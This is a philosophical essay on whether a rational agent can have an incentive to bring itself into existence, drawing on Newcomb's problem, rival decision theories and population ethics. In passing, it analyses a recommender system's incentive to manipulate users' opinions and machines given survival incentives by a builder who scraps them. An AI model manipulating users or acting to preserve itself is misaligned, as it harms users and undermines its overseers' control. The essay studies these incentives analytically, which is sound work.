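# Can a rational agent be given an incentive to bring itself into existence?

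## What an incentive is and how decision theories judge choices

An incentive is a reward or penalty that depends on what someone does. Employers use bonuses to get people to work, and cities use fines to stop drivers parking on the pavement. It is much less clear whether a reward could get someone to exist. The question sounds odd for people, but it comes up in the philosophy of rational choice, in arguments about parents and evolution, and in discussions of future AI systems, whose builders might predict how a system will behave before building it. Answering it requires some definitions from decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it does not know everything, and a few cases on which decision theorists still disagree.

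### Options, outcomes and incentives

An agent is anything that chooses between courses of action, called its options, based on what it believes and wants. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein 2017) uses a model in which an action and a state of the world together determine an outcome, and a utility function gives each outcome a number that represents how good or bad the agent judges it to be. The agent seldom knows the state, so it calculates an option's expected utility by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by that outcome's probability and adding up the results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* sums up the standard theory as choosing the act with the highest expected utility.

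Suppose a warehouse worker is deciding whether to take a Saturday shift. She values the day off at $120 and the shift, after weighing the effort against the pay, at $100, so she stays home. If her manager then offers a $50 bonus to anyone who comes in, the shift is worth $150 to her and she goes to work. A $50 fine for staying home would have the same effect, because it would reduce the value of the day off to $70. A $50 gift to every employee, whether or not they come in, would not change her decision, because it would raise the value of the shift to $150 and the day off to $170.

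She also has to think the bonus is likely enough. If she thinks the manager will pay it with probability p, the shift is worth $100 + $50 × p to her, which exceeds $120 only when p is above 40%. An incentive therefore has to change how the options compare in the agent's view, so a reward she gets whichever option she takes is not an incentive, however large it is.

### Three senses of existence

The worker in the Saturday example exists throughout, which is too obvious to mention. But when the reward or penalty is existence itself, "existence" can mean three different things.

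Coming into existence is the event by which an agent first exists, so every choice the agent makes comes later. Continued existence is an existing agent's survival from now on, which its choices can affect. A patient who takes an unpleasant medicine to stay alive has an incentive in the sense above, because she compares living on with dying and the difference motivates her to take it. Never existing is the outcome in which nothing ever creates the agent. It differs from death, though the two are easy to confuse, because death happens to someone who already existed and had a history and usually plans.

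Arguments on this subject tend to shift from continued existence to coming into existence. "Agents want to exist" is plausible as a claim about continued existence, but an agent can't choose anything before it exists. Some conclude that existence is never among an agent's options. The main complication is prediction. If someone acts today on a forecast of what an agent would choose tomorrow, today's event and tomorrow's choice are connected, even though no influence runs backwards in time. Philosophers have studied such connections mostly through Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor decides whether to put money in a box by forecasting an agent's choice.

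### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem around 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed it in print in 1969. An agent stands before two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take box B alone or both boxes. A predictor that has been right 99% of the time has already predicted the choice. It put the million in box B if it expected the agent to take only that box, and left box B empty if it expected the agent to take both. The predictor has since gone away. What should the agent do?

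Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that an agent should choose the act whose causal effects are best. Nothing a follower of CDT does now can alter the contents of box B. Let p be his probability that it is full. Taking box B alone is worth $1,000,000 × p, and taking both is worth $1,000,000 × p + $1,000. Whatever p is, the second figure is $1,000 higher, so he takes both boxes. The predictor can foresee this choice and leave box B empty, so the follower of CDT usually leaves with $1,000.

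Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that an agent should choose the act that would be the best news about the world. If an agent takes only box B, the million is very probably there, so the expected payoff is 99% of $1,000,000, or $990,000. If the agent takes both boxes, box B is very probably empty, so the expected payoff is 99% of $1,000 plus 1% of $1,001,000, or $11,000. An agent who follows EDT therefore takes only box B. With these payoffs, the same holds for any predictor that is more than 50.05% accurate, provided it is equally reliable about both kinds of chooser.

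An agent who follows functional decision theory (FDT) also takes one box, but for a different reason. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) ask the agent to treat her decision as the output of a procedure, and to choose as if she were fixing that output wherever anyone runs or predicts the procedure. They compare this to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If both work and both compute 6288 + 1048, both display 7336, though neither affects the other. A good predictor has a model of how the agent decides, which is something like the second calculator. So when an FDT agent imagines taking both boxes, she also imagines that the predictor foresaw it and that box B is probably empty. Her expected payoffs are therefore the same as before, $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both.

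EDT and FDT disagree when a correlation has no predictor behind it. In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion causes both a liking for smoking and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. A simple EDT agent refuses to smoke, because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. CDT and FDT agents smoke. In FDT's terms, the lesion does not depend on what anyone's reasoning concludes, because it does not model that reasoning. Yudkowsky and Soares think the example is badly confused, partly because it requires agents who do not know their own desires, but it does show that FDT is more selective than EDT about which correlations should count. It is less clear how to select them in general. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) point out in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* that an experimenter can measure what causes what, at least in principle, but nobody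 has yet said how to find out from observation which events depend on the output of a decision procedure.

Nozick remarked that nearly everyone finds the answer to Newcomb's problem obvious, but that people divide almost evenly over what it is. Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, report that Newcomb himself would have taken only box B because he saw no point in fighting a godlike being. The standard answer from defenders of CDT to the complaint that their theory leaves people poor is that the predictor has decided to pay people for being irrational, and that a sufficiently odd benefactor could reward any mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this predictor responds only to which boxes it expects the agent to take, not to how the agent decides, and that any agent can take one box. Their reply seems right, but it will not persuade someone who thinks that,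 once the boxes are on the table, the only question is whether to take another $1,000.

The dispute is still open. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, defends CDT by asking how a predictor could work. A predictor that relies on statistical patterns, such as people's histories and test results, could be accurate enough for EDT to favour one box, but Neal thinks it is clear that one should take both. Near-perfect accuracy, he argues, would require the predictor to simulate the person's thoughts. In that case, if a faithful simulation would be conscious, the person choosing cannot tell whether she is the original or the simulation. If she is the simulation, her choice causes the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty, and CDT itself then favours one box. If Neal is right, a description of such a case must specify how the predictor makes its forecast.

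### Seeing the money first

In a variant due to the philosopher Gary Drescher, both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts the million in box B if and only if it forecasts that the agent would leave the $1,000 if she saw both boxes full. The question is whether an agent who sees the million should still leave the $1,000.

CDT and EDT both recommend taking both boxes here, since that yields $1,001,000 and taking box B alone yields $1,000,000. The agent can already see what is in box B, so her choice gives her no further evidence about it. But followers of either theory almost never find box B full, because the predictor foresees that they would take both boxes and leaves it empty. An FDT agent takes only box B. She asks what her procedure should output when she sees a full box. If it output "take both", the predictor would most likely have left box B empty, and she would not be looking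 at a million dollars.

Most people who hear this case agree with CDT and EDT, but many of them disagree with both theories about Parfit's hitchhiker, a case named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take him to the city if he will withdraw $1,000 there and give it to her. She cannot make him pay once they arrive, but she can tell with 99% accuracy whether he intends to, and she drives on without him if she thinks he does not. Death would be as bad for him as losing $1,000,000. Once he is safe in the city, should he pay?

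A CDT agent sees nothing further to gain by paying. An EDT agent, who already knows that he is safe, would regard paying only as news of a $1,000 loss. Neither can honestly promise to pay, so the driver leaves them both behind. An FDT agent pays, and so gets the lift. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this is the transparent-box problem in a different setting, and *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) also treats the two as equivalent. The arithmetic supports this, since a disposition to pay leaves the hitchhiker $979,010 better off in expectation than a disposition to refuse, and a disposition to leave the $1,000 behind is worth the same amount in the transparent-box problem. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute the difference in people's reactions to vividness and to the moral associations of breaking a promise to a rescuer. Gratitude may be a good reason to pay, but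 including it changes the hitchhiker's utility function, and the case then no longer tests the decision theories.

The hitchhiker's continued existence is at stake. He is alive when the driver stops, and he can think about what sort of man he had better be.

### Policies and commitments

In the transparent case, the predictor forecasts what the agent would do if she saw a full box. The forecast has to be conditional because, as MacDermott and colleagues note, an agent could resolve to take one box only when the million was missing, which would make a simple forecast of "one box" or "two boxes" false either way. The predictor therefore forecasts a policy, a rule for what the agent would do in each situation she could face. She can see a full box or an empty one, and take one box or two, so there are four policies. On the model in Yudkowsky and Soares, with a predictor that is right 99% of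 the time, their expected winnings are as follows.

| If box B is full | If box B is empty | Expected winnings |
|---|---|---|
| take only B | take both | $990,010 |
| take only B | take only B | $990,000 |
| take both | take both | $11,000 |
| take both | take only B | $10,010 |

An agent with the best of these policies is almost certain to be in the favorable situation because her policy is to give up $1,000 there.

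An agent can acquire a good policy by making a commitment, an earlier act that settles a later choice by removing an option or making it worse than the alternative. If the hitchhiker could sign a contract in the desert that cost him $5,000 for failing to pay $1,000, he would pay in the city under any of the theories. He would have set an incentive for his later self. Followers of CDT accept this. Yudkowsky (2010) observes in *Timeless Decision Theory* that a CDT agent who could irrevocably resolve to take one box before the predictor examined him would do so at once, because the resolution would cause the predictor to fill the box. The same agent would see no reason to bind himself in a case like the smoking lesion, because his resolution could not affect whether he already had the lesion.

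Yudkowsky and Soares go further, saying that if it is rational to commit to an act, it is rational to behave predictably as though one had committed to it, without the trouble of a contract. Some causal decision theorists reject this step. They hold that it can be rational to turn oneself into a person who will later act irrationally, but that the later act is still irrational.

A commitment can help a CDT agent only if she makes it before the forecast, and she must exist to make it. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) gives an example in which she cannot meet both conditions. A predictor bases its forecast on the agent's DNA at birth, so at any time after her birth the forecast is already in place and CDT still favours taking both boxes.

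### Choosing before looking

Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, does not rely on the earlier moment. An agent who follows it asks which policy looks best before she takes any observation into account, and then does what that policy prescribes for her situation. Soares and Levinstein describe FDT as a generalisation of UDT, and in the cases above the two lead to the same acts.

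An updateless agent still looks at the boxes, and what she does depends on what she sees, because a policy pairs observations with acts. But she doesn't use the sight of the money when she works out how good each policy is, because her policy helps determine what she sees. If she first learns that box B is full and only then compares policies, "take both" comes out best at $1,001,000, but an agent who compares policies that way rarely finds a full box. MacDermott and colleagues show that matching the best prior commitment requires both evaluating policies instead of acts and evaluating them before the observation instead of after it. They also show that an updateless version of CDT, with an ordinary causal notion of dependence, takes one box in the transparent case. It does so because it refuses to update, and it doesn't need FDT's idea of shared procedures.

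The objection is intuitive because an updateless agent can see $1,001,000, know she could take all of it, and still leave $1,000 behind. Her defenders reply that other agents rarely get that opportunity. A harder problem, which I think is at least as serious as the lost $1,000, is deciding which standpoint counts as "before".

*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* points out that under CDT the best policy depends on which earlier perspective the agent adopts. In the box cases, the natural perspective is the moment before the predictor acts. But every agent has also observed that it exists, and this observation is as old as any other it has. An agent that sets aside its observation of the money might set this one aside too, and judge its policies from a point at which its own creation was still uncertain.

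## The argument that existence cannot be chosen

In *You're in Newcomb's Box*, HonoreDB (2011) asked readers of LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, whether to turn down $100 if their creator had made only the people it predicted would refuse the money. One commenter answered that "existing people can be rewarded or punished. Non-existing people cannot", and called any promise or threat to a non-existing person a sucker's bait. Another pointed out that embryos can't think, so by the time a person can consider the question she has already passed her creator's filter. A third remarked that anyone choosing a strategy exists, since otherwise she would not be deciding anything.

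These comments leave most of the argument unstated. The following reconstruction has three premises:

1. Only an agent that exists can choose.
2. An incentive works by changing how an agent's options compare.
3. Whenever an agent chooses, it has already come into existence.

According to the argument, if all three are true, none of an agent's options can change whether it came into existence, so it cannot be given an incentive to bring itself into existence.

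Someone might try to create such an incentive in two ways. She could offer a reward for coming into existence, say $1,000,000 to any agent that does so. But every agent that hears the offer already exists, so it gets the money whatever it does next, like the employees who all received the $50 gift. Or she could offer existence itself as the reward for something else: "Do as I ask, and you will turn out to have existed." But an agent that hears this already exists, and refusing can't change that.

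The argument does not apply to continued existence. A threat to switch a machine off tomorrow can change what it does today.

### How well the premises hold up

It is hard to deny that only existing agents choose, but facts about what an agent would have chosen can still affect what other people do, even if that agent never exists. An engineer can know how much weight a bridge would bear before anyone builds it, and a creator might likewise know what a machine would choose before building it. The creator needs only a true answer about what the machine would do.

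A creator might also make its forecast by running a detailed simulation. Something may then be choosing before the creator builds anything, but that simulated agent already exists when it chooses. One commenter on *You're in Newcomb's Box* came to understand the case as a simulation like this, in which the person deciding might still be being created. The simulated agent's choice may determine whether the creator builds a second version of it or whether it continues in a new form, and it may care a great deal about either. If the simulation and the finished machine are one agent, that agent came into existence when the simulation started.

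Time travel is a stranger test, because a time traveller's act could be among the causes of his own birth. One commenter imagined learning that a man who claimed to be his grandchild had murdered his grandmother's fiancé. Given a time machine, he would fake the murder and take the fiancé to the future, so that his family history still led to his birth. He would be acting to bring about his own existence, but he would already know that he had been born. Another commenter argued that a traveller who set out to kill his grandfather would fail for one reason or another. If that is right, a time traveller has no option that leads to his never having existed. Someone who thinks the past could turn out differently would have to reject the third premise for time travellers, though it would still hold for everyone else.

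A more ordinary doubt is that people and machines seldom appear all at once. A half-finished machine might already make simple choices and influence the rest of its construction. If so, the machine already exists, and it is influencing its continued existence and what it will become. This reply saves the premise, but partly by defining anything that can make choices as already existing. The argument therefore doesn't cover some of what people might loosely call an agent "helping to create itself."

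The premise about incentives follows from the definition of an incentive, but it does not settle how an agent should compare its options. In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, an FDT agent declines the extra $1,000 even though nothing she does can remove the million. The reconstructed argument therefore needs a further premise, that an agent should ignore anything it cannot change. Followers of CDT and EDT can accept this premise in the cases at issue, but followers of FDT and UDT reject it. One of HonoreDB's readers objected on these grounds, saying that the reply "I already exist" would also justify taking both transparent boxes.

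The comparison with the transparent boxes is close but not exact. An agent facing transparent boxes might find box B empty, and her policy includes an instruction for that situation, whereas no agent ever finds that it does not exist, so its policy has no instruction for non-existence. The existence case therefore avoids one common complaint about the transparent boxes, that the agent must commit to leaving $1,000 beside an empty box. But because the agent never experiences the bad outcome, it is also harder to say for whom the outcome is bad.

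### Incentives and causal paths

If incentives work only through the effects of an agent's choices, the argument can be tested precisely. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) represents a decision problem as a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. In one example, a system recommends posts to get as many clicks as possible. The posts affect the user's opinions, which affect what she clicks on, so the system may have an incentive to manipulate her opinions. If its designers instead reward it for the clicks that a separate model predicts she would make with her original opinions, changing her opinions no longer increases its reward, and the incentive disappears.

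Everitt and colleagues distinguish whether an agent would benefit from controlling a feature of the world, X, from whether its decision can affect X. Both must hold for the agent to have what they call an instrumental control incentive, a reason to use X as a means to higher utility. For example, a system that shows posts to a user would benefit from controlling the opinions she held before she saw any, since some users are easier to please than others. But it can't change those opinions, so it has no instrumental control incentive over them.

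Their definition uses a thought experiment. Hold fixed everything the agent observes, and call it o. Then imagine that the agent had made some decision d, but let that change affect only X and whatever X goes on to affect. If U is the agent's utility and X_d is the value X would have taken under d, there is an incentive to control X when, for every optimal policy,

E[U with X set to X_d | o] ≠ E[U | o].

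In words, the agent's expected utility would be different if its decision could act only through X. Everitt and colleagues prove that such an incentive is possible in a diagram if and only if the diagram contains a causal path from the decision, through X, to utility.

An agent's survival can lie on a causal path from its decision to its utility. A delivery robot decides whether to recharge, and its charge determines whether it is still running tomorrow, which determines how many parcels it delivers. If its utility depends on parcels, it may have an incentive to survive. The robot's creation cannot lie on such a path, because the robot had to exist before it could decide anything. The causal path runs from creation to decision, and since these diagrams contain no loops, no path runs back. Had the robot decided differently, its creation would have been the same, and so would any utility that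 its creation brought.

The result is stronger for creation than for survival. A path only shows that an incentive is possible. A robot that valued nothing it might do tomorrow, including delivering parcels, would have no reason to recharge. Without a path, as with creation, there can be no incentive whatever the robot values. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) extends the point from incentives to intentions, which concern the reasons for which an agent chose its policy. An agent can cause an outcome intentionally only if there is the same kind of path, so on this account no agent can intend its own creation.

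But this does not refute FDT. Everitt and colleagues assume that every arrow in their diagrams stands for a causal link, and their definition takes the agent's observations as given, presumably including the observation that it exists. A follower of FDT denies that only causal links matter, and a causal diagram leaves out the connection between the robot's reasoning and a forecast of it. The criterion therefore shows only that creation offers no incentive of the kind CDT recognises, though that is a substantial result.

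The diagram changes if someone else makes the decision. Suppose a programmer writes the robot's software, and a factory owner will build the robot only if, after reading the code, she expects it to be honest. The diagram now has a path from the programmer's decision, through the owner's forecast and the robot's creation, to whatever the programmer wants the robot for. This gives the programmer an ordinary incentive to write honest software. The programmer can also commit the robot in advance. According to the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, someone who binds her future self to take one box turns that self into an automaton, which carries out the plan without making a decision. A robot bound in this way will be honest, but the incentive belonged to the programmer, not the robot.

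### Selection

A dog breeder who wants gentle dogs can give a dog a treat whenever it behaves gently, or she can breed only from gentle parents. The treats are an incentive, because the same dog behaves differently when it expects a treat. Breeding is selection, which means deciding which agents will exist based on how one expects them to behave. Selection changes which dogs exist, but it is not an incentive, because no puppy becomes gentler in order to be born.

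A builder's choice of what to build can look like the effect of an incentive. Suppose she has 1,000 designs for machines. If she built them all, 300 would repay her part of what they earned and 700 would keep everything. She builds only the ones she expects to repay her, and she judges each design correctly 99% of the time. She ends up with 297 machines that repay her and 7 that do not, so almost 98% of her machines repay her, though only 30% of her designs would. Each machine does exactly what it would have done if she had built all 1,000, but someone who saw only the finished machines might think that the prospect of existing had motivated them.

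A commenter on HonoreDB's post made a similar point about inference. If a process favours people who behave in a certain way, we should expect the people who exist to behave that way more often. But it does not follow that a person who behaves that way makes her own existence more likely.

The two differ in what would happen if the builder changed her rule after the machines were running. If she stopped considering repayment when choosing designs, her existing machines would carry on as before. But if she had been paying them a bonus for each repayment and stopped, some might stop repaying her.

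Selection creates incentives for agents that already exist. If the builder inspects her machines every year and scraps those she expects to keep their earnings, a machine that wants to continue existing has a reason to repay her, provided that its behaviour this year affects what she expects it to do next year. Selection before creation is different because the agents it affects do not yet exist and so cannot respond.

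Newcomb's problem is a possible counterexample to this argument, because its predictor also acts before the choice and its reward still seems to give people a reason to take one box. The builder's rule has the same form as the predictor's, which, as *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* stresses, depends only on the expected decision. However, a person who takes both boxes exists, gets $1,000 and may wish she were a different sort of person, while a design that the builder rejects never becomes a machine that could wish for anything. Whether this difference matters depends on how an agent should value its policies.

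### Two ways to value a policy

The builder's case can make the disagreement exact. The formulas below, like the numbered premises, are a reconstruction. Suppose a machine that kept everything would have a utility of 110, and that repaying the builder would cost it 10. Write u(policy) for the expected utility of a policy if the machine exists, so that u(keep) is 110 and u(repay) is 100. A machine that judges its policies from within existence uses

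value of a policy = u(policy),

and keeps its earnings. It may be very glad to exist, but this makes no difference. If it values its own creation at 1,000, the two totals become 1,110 and 1,100, and keeping everything is still better by 10. The value of its creation is a constant, which cancels when the machine compares its policies.

The calculation is different from a standpoint at which nobody yet knows whether the machine will exist. Let c(policy) be the chance that the builder creates the machine, given its policy, and let n be the value of never existing. Then

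value of a policy = c(policy) × u(policy) + (1 − c(policy)) × n.

This equals n + c(policy) × (u(policy) − n). So a policy can gain value by making the machine better off if it exists. It can also gain value by making the machine more likely to exist, as long as existing under that policy is better than never existing. The table shows the results for builders of different accuracy and two values of n.

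| c(repay) | c(keep) | n | Value of repaying | Value of keeping | Better policy before existence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 50 | 55 | keep |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 80 | 90 | 95 | keep |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | 0 | 60 | 55 | repay |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | 80 | 92 | 95 | keep |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 99 | 1.1 | repay |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 80 | 99.8 | 80.3 | repay |

If the builder tosses a coin, c is 0.50 for both policies, and keeping everything is better by 5 whatever n is. More generally, if c is the same for every policy and above zero, the difference between two policies is c times the difference in their u, so n drops out and both formulas rank the policies in the same order. The rankings can differ only if the chance of creation depends on the policy, and most ways that agents come to exist involve no one who can forecast their choices with any precision.

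Even when a forecast exists, decision theorists disagree about what "given its policy" means. An EDT agent who sets aside her knowledge that she exists counts any correlation between her policy and her creation, while an FDT agent counts only a forecast or other process that depends on how she decides. So for the same builder, c can vary with the policy under one theory and stay constant under another.

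If the machine takes into account that it exists, the probability that it exists is 1 whatever its policy, and the formula for the earlier standpoint reduces to the other formula, u(policy). So which formula is right depends on whether an agent should set aside the knowledge that it exists when it compares its policies.

The argument for using that knowledge is that the machine has it and it is certain. Among the machines that exist, those that keep their earnings also end up with more, 110 rather than 100. Several commenters on *You're in Newcomb's Box* argued in this way that people who take the extra $100 win, since they exist and so do the people who turn it down. This reverses the usual complaint that taking both boxes leaves people poor. Others would reply that the comparison leaves out everyone the creator rejected, whom nobody can observe.

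One commenter defended the earlier standpoint by arguing that updating on one's own existence is dangerous, because no one can ever update on her own non-existence. A medical test may come back positive or negative, and a patient can plan sensibly for both results, but an agent that checks whether it exists always gets the same answer. This shows that the observation is unusual, and it gives some support to the idea that an agent should not use it to break a bargain it would have wanted to make. But the machine was never in a position to make a bargain. The programmer is the one who can compare both outcomes before the builder decides, and prefer a machine that repays.

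Another commenter tried to avoid the problem by reading UDT as advice to do the best for every copy of oneself that faces the decision. Copies that never exist never face it, so on this reading the agent should take the extra money. The commenter then noticed that the same reading seemed to recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's original problem, which UDT rejects, and was left unsure.

Someone else suggested that total utilitarians would turn the money down and average utilitarians would take it. Total utilitarians judge an outcome by the sum of everyone's wellbeing, and average utilitarians by the average among people who exist. This fits the formulas well. In the builder's case, averaging over the machines that exist gives u(policy). Adding up their utilities gives a total proportional to c(policy) × u(policy), which is the formula for the earlier standpoint with n set at zero, as long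 as the builder doesn't make something else instead. This suggests that the disagreement is partly about what an agent values. A machine that cares only about how well it does from now on has no reason to consider c, but one that wants the world to be one in which it was likely to exist might care about c a great deal. It would still need a reason to think that its choice and the builder's forecast vary together.

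Whether repaying is the better policy, judged before the machine exists, also depends on n, the value of never existing. If the builder is only slightly more likely to build a machine that repays than one that does not, with c at 0.60 and 0.50 respectively, repaying is better only if n is below 50. If she is 99% accurate, it is better if n is below about 99.9. If she never makes a mistake, c is 1 for a machine that repays and 0 for one that does not, so repaying is better if n is below 100, the value of existing and repaying. No degree of accuracy can make repaying better if a machine that repays would be no better off than one that never existed.

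## Whether never existing can be better or worse for an agent

Whether the machine does better to repay its builder depends on n, the value of never existing. So far we have assigned n a number, but an incentive requires a difference in value between outcomes, and many philosophers deny that existing and never existing differ in value. They have mostly debated this question about people, because it bears on decisions about having children and on policies that affect who will be born. An interview with the philosopher Hilary Greaves, 80,000 Hours' *Hilary Greaves on Pascal's mugging, strong longtermism*, opens with a simple version of the puzzle. Suppose you would never have existed without the First World War. If your life is good, it may seem that the war was better for you, but without the war you would not have existed to be worse off.

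### The argument against comparing

John Broome argues that living cannot be better for someone than never having lived. Suppose Ann's good life is better for her than never having lived. Then if she had never lived, that would have been worse for her. But in that case, Broome writes, "there would have been no her for it to be worse for". The same reasoning rules out the claim that a wretched life is worse for someone than never existing.

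Bykvist (2007), in *The Benefits of Coming into Existence*, bases a similar argument on two principles. The first, Converse, is that if one outcome is better for Ann than another, the other is worse for her. This is as hard to deny as the claim that if one person is taller than another, the other is shorter. The second, Accessibility, is that if one outcome is better or worse for Ann than another, it would still be better or worse for her if that first outcome came about. If existing is better for Ann than never existing, then by Converse never existing is worse for her, and by Accessibility it would still be worse for her if she never existed. That is impossible if nothing has value for someone who doesn't exist.

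The philosopher Ingmar Persson holds that people who never exist are still beings of some sort, and that never existing is worse for them. Bykvist and Campbell (2020) criticise this view in *Persson's Merely Possible Persons*. In an earlier paper, Bykvist answers proposals of this kind by saying that a merely possible person is not a person, just as a merely possible fat man is not a fat man.

In *On the value of coming into existence*, Holtug (2001) defends the view that never existing can be better or worse for someone than existing, partly by arguing that never existing has zero value. A life in which nothing good or bad happens has zero value for the person who lives it. Nothing good or bad happens to someone who never exists, so never existing has zero value too. Broome objects that having no value differs from having zero value. Logic, for example, has no temperature, but it isn't colder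 than the ocean. Bykvist adds that if everyone who never exists counted as having zero welfare, a society could achieve perfect equality only by bringing everyone else down to zero.

### Good without being better

Even if existing cannot be better for Ann than never existing, it might still be good for her. Bykvist distinguishes absolute benefits, which put a person in a good state, from comparative benefits, which put her in a better state than some alternative. A treatment that reduces a dying patient's pain without removing it is only a comparative benefit. Bykvist thinks creating a person with a good life gives her only an absolute benefit.

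The distinction matters in law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* (2009) describes "wrongful life" claims, in which a child with a serious disorder sues a doctor or laboratory whose negligence led to its birth. Negligence law requires comparative harm, but without the negligence the child would never have existed. According to Bykvist, even a child whose life is not worth living has suffered no comparative harm, though it has suffered an absolute harm.

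McMahan (2013), in *Causing People to Exist and Saving People's Lives*, calls absolute benefits of this sort "existential benefits". In one of his examples, someone can cause a person, P, to exist and live for 80 years, cause P to exist and live for 60, or cause nobody to exist. Both lives would be well worth living, so both would be good for P. The longer life would be better for him than the shorter one, but neither would be better for him than never existing.

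This resembles the machine's position. The machine's values of 110 for keeping its earnings and 100 for repaying are both values of existing, so it can compare them on McMahan's view. But if those numbers measure welfare, his view provides no value n for never existing to compare them with. Existence could then be good for the machine without being a reward that could motivate it, because existing would not be better for it than never existing.

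A creator could still have a reason to confer such a benefit, and McMahan thinks she does. Frick (2014) disagrees in *'Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People'*, which defends the "Procreation Asymmetry", the view that there is a strong moral reason not to create a life that would not be worth living, but no moral reason to create a life just because it would be worth living. Frick argues that our reasons to confer well-being on people are conditional on their existence, much as we have reason to keep the promises we make but no reason to make more promises just to keep them. On this view, a builder should treat a machine well if she makes one, but its future happiness gives her no reason to make it. Frick's claim is about what creators owe, so it leaves open how the machine should rank outcomes.

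Such views cannot be put into the formula by treating never existing as equal in value to any good life. Broome shows why in his part of a two-part symposium, Broome and Morton's *The Value of a Person* (1994). In his example, a couple can have no child, a child with a wellbeing of 1, or the same child with a wellbeing of 2, and nobody else is affected. If having no child were exactly as good as each of the other options, those two options would be equally good, but a wellbeing of 2 is plainly better for the child. For the same reason, n cannot equal both 100 and 110. In his lists of people's wellbeing, Broome uses the symbol Ω rather than a number for anyone who does not exist.

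### Ranking never existing from within a life

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015), in *The Value of Existence*, argue that Broome's conclusion doesn't follow. In their view, "better for" is a relation between a person and two states of affairs, and it can hold only if all three exist. Ann exists, and so does the state of her never having lived, because states of affairs are abstract and can exist without coming about. So her life can be better for her than never having lived, and never having lived can be worse for her. But if she had never lived, the relation would not have held, because she would not have existed, and so never existing would not have been worse for her.

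This amounts to rejecting Accessibility when one of the outcomes lacks the person. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz suggest that the principle seems obvious because people usually compare outcomes that both contain the person. Derek Parfit came close to the same reply in an appendix to *Reasons and Persons* (1984), where he observed that because a person exists, we can refer to him when we describe the world in which he never existed. But Parfit concluded only that causing someone to exist can be good for them, not that it can be better for them.

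Arrhenius and Rabinowicz also need to explain how Ann can rank never existing if she would then have had no welfare. They reject the idea that her welfare would have been zero. They imagine a guardian angel who cares only about Ann. For her sake, the angel would prefer a life with positive welfare to no life, and no life to a life with negative welfare. The angel can have these preferences without believing that an Ann who never existed would feel anything or have any level of welfare.

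Bykvist accepts the angel's preferences but explains them differently. An angel who wishes that Ann had never been born, because her life is terrible, wants to prevent bad things from happening to her. Never existing would be good because of what it prevents, as a vaccine is. Bykvist is willing to call it "preventively better", but he denies that it is a benefit, since nobody could ever enjoy it. He also objects on practical grounds. If existing is worse for a miserable person only when she exists, a simple rule against making things worse for people implies that creating her is wrong if someone does it but not if they refrain. The rule therefore can't be used by someone who is still deciding, although Bykvist grants that a defender could revise it.

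Both sides agree that nobody is better or worse off in a world where they never exist. They disagree only about whether "better for" has to mean "better off". If Arrhenius and Rabinowicz are right, a machine that sets aside its knowledge that it exists can still give n a place on its scale. The angel's preferences suggest that this place is at the border between lives that are worth living and lives that are not. But the ranking holds for the machine only if it exists, and by then it cannot choose never to have existed. The ranking would therefore give it a reason to be glad that it exists, but not an incentive to bring itself into existence.

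The philosopher David Benatar would give n a different value. He argues that the absence of pain is good even if nobody is there to enjoy it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if someone is deprived of it. He concludes that never existing is better than any life that contains some pain. If he is right, no creator could offer such a life as a reward, although she might use it as a threat.

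### Preferences about worlds without the agent

The dispute so far has been about welfare, but incentives work through preferences, and an agent's utility function can cover outcomes in which the agent doesn't exist. For example, an adoptive mother might prefer that, if she had never lived, another family would have adopted her children rather than leaving them in an orphanage.

Bykvist does not object to such comparisons. He agrees that a person can rank existing and never existing if "better for" only means "preferred by", and he does not apply Accessibility to preferences. But he rejects the step from a person's preferences to her welfare, because people want many things for the sake of others. The adoptive mother's children may fare better in one of the worlds without her, but that doesn't make that world better for her.

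A paperclip maximiser is an imaginary AI that wants only for there to be as many paperclips as possible. Suppose there would be 11,000 paperclips if it existed and kept all its steel, 10,000 if it existed and handed some back to its builder, and 5,000 if it never existed. Its n is 5,000, the number of paperclips that other people would make without it. We can therefore work out n without deciding whether never existing is bad for the maximiser, or whether it has any welfare at all.

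If the builder would otherwise have made an identical machine that handed back steel, n would be 10,000, and the maximiser would gain nothing by being the one she made. If she would otherwise have made a machine that produced 20,000 paperclips, the maximiser would prefer never to have existed. An agent can therefore have a definite value of n without valuing its own existence for its own sake. For an agent that cares only about its own welfare, whether n has any value depends on whether existing can be compared with never existing.

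### Where to put zero

The zero of a utility scale is arbitrary, like the zero of the Celsius scale, because adding the same number to every outcome's utility doesn't change an agent's choices. But if the outcomes in which the agent exists already have utilities, setting the utility of never existing at zero determines how each of them compares with never existing.

The builder is again only slightly more likely to create a machine that repays her (probability 0.60) than one that doesn't (0.50). Never existing has a utility of zero in both rows below. The second row adds 80 to the utility of every outcome in which the machine exists.

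| Utility if it exists | Value of repaying | Value of keeping | Better policy before existence |
|---|---|---|---|
| repay 20, keep 30 | 0.60 × 20 = 12 | 0.50 × 30 = 15 | keep |
| repay 100, keep 110 | 0.60 × 100 = 60 | 0.50 × 110 = 55 | repay |

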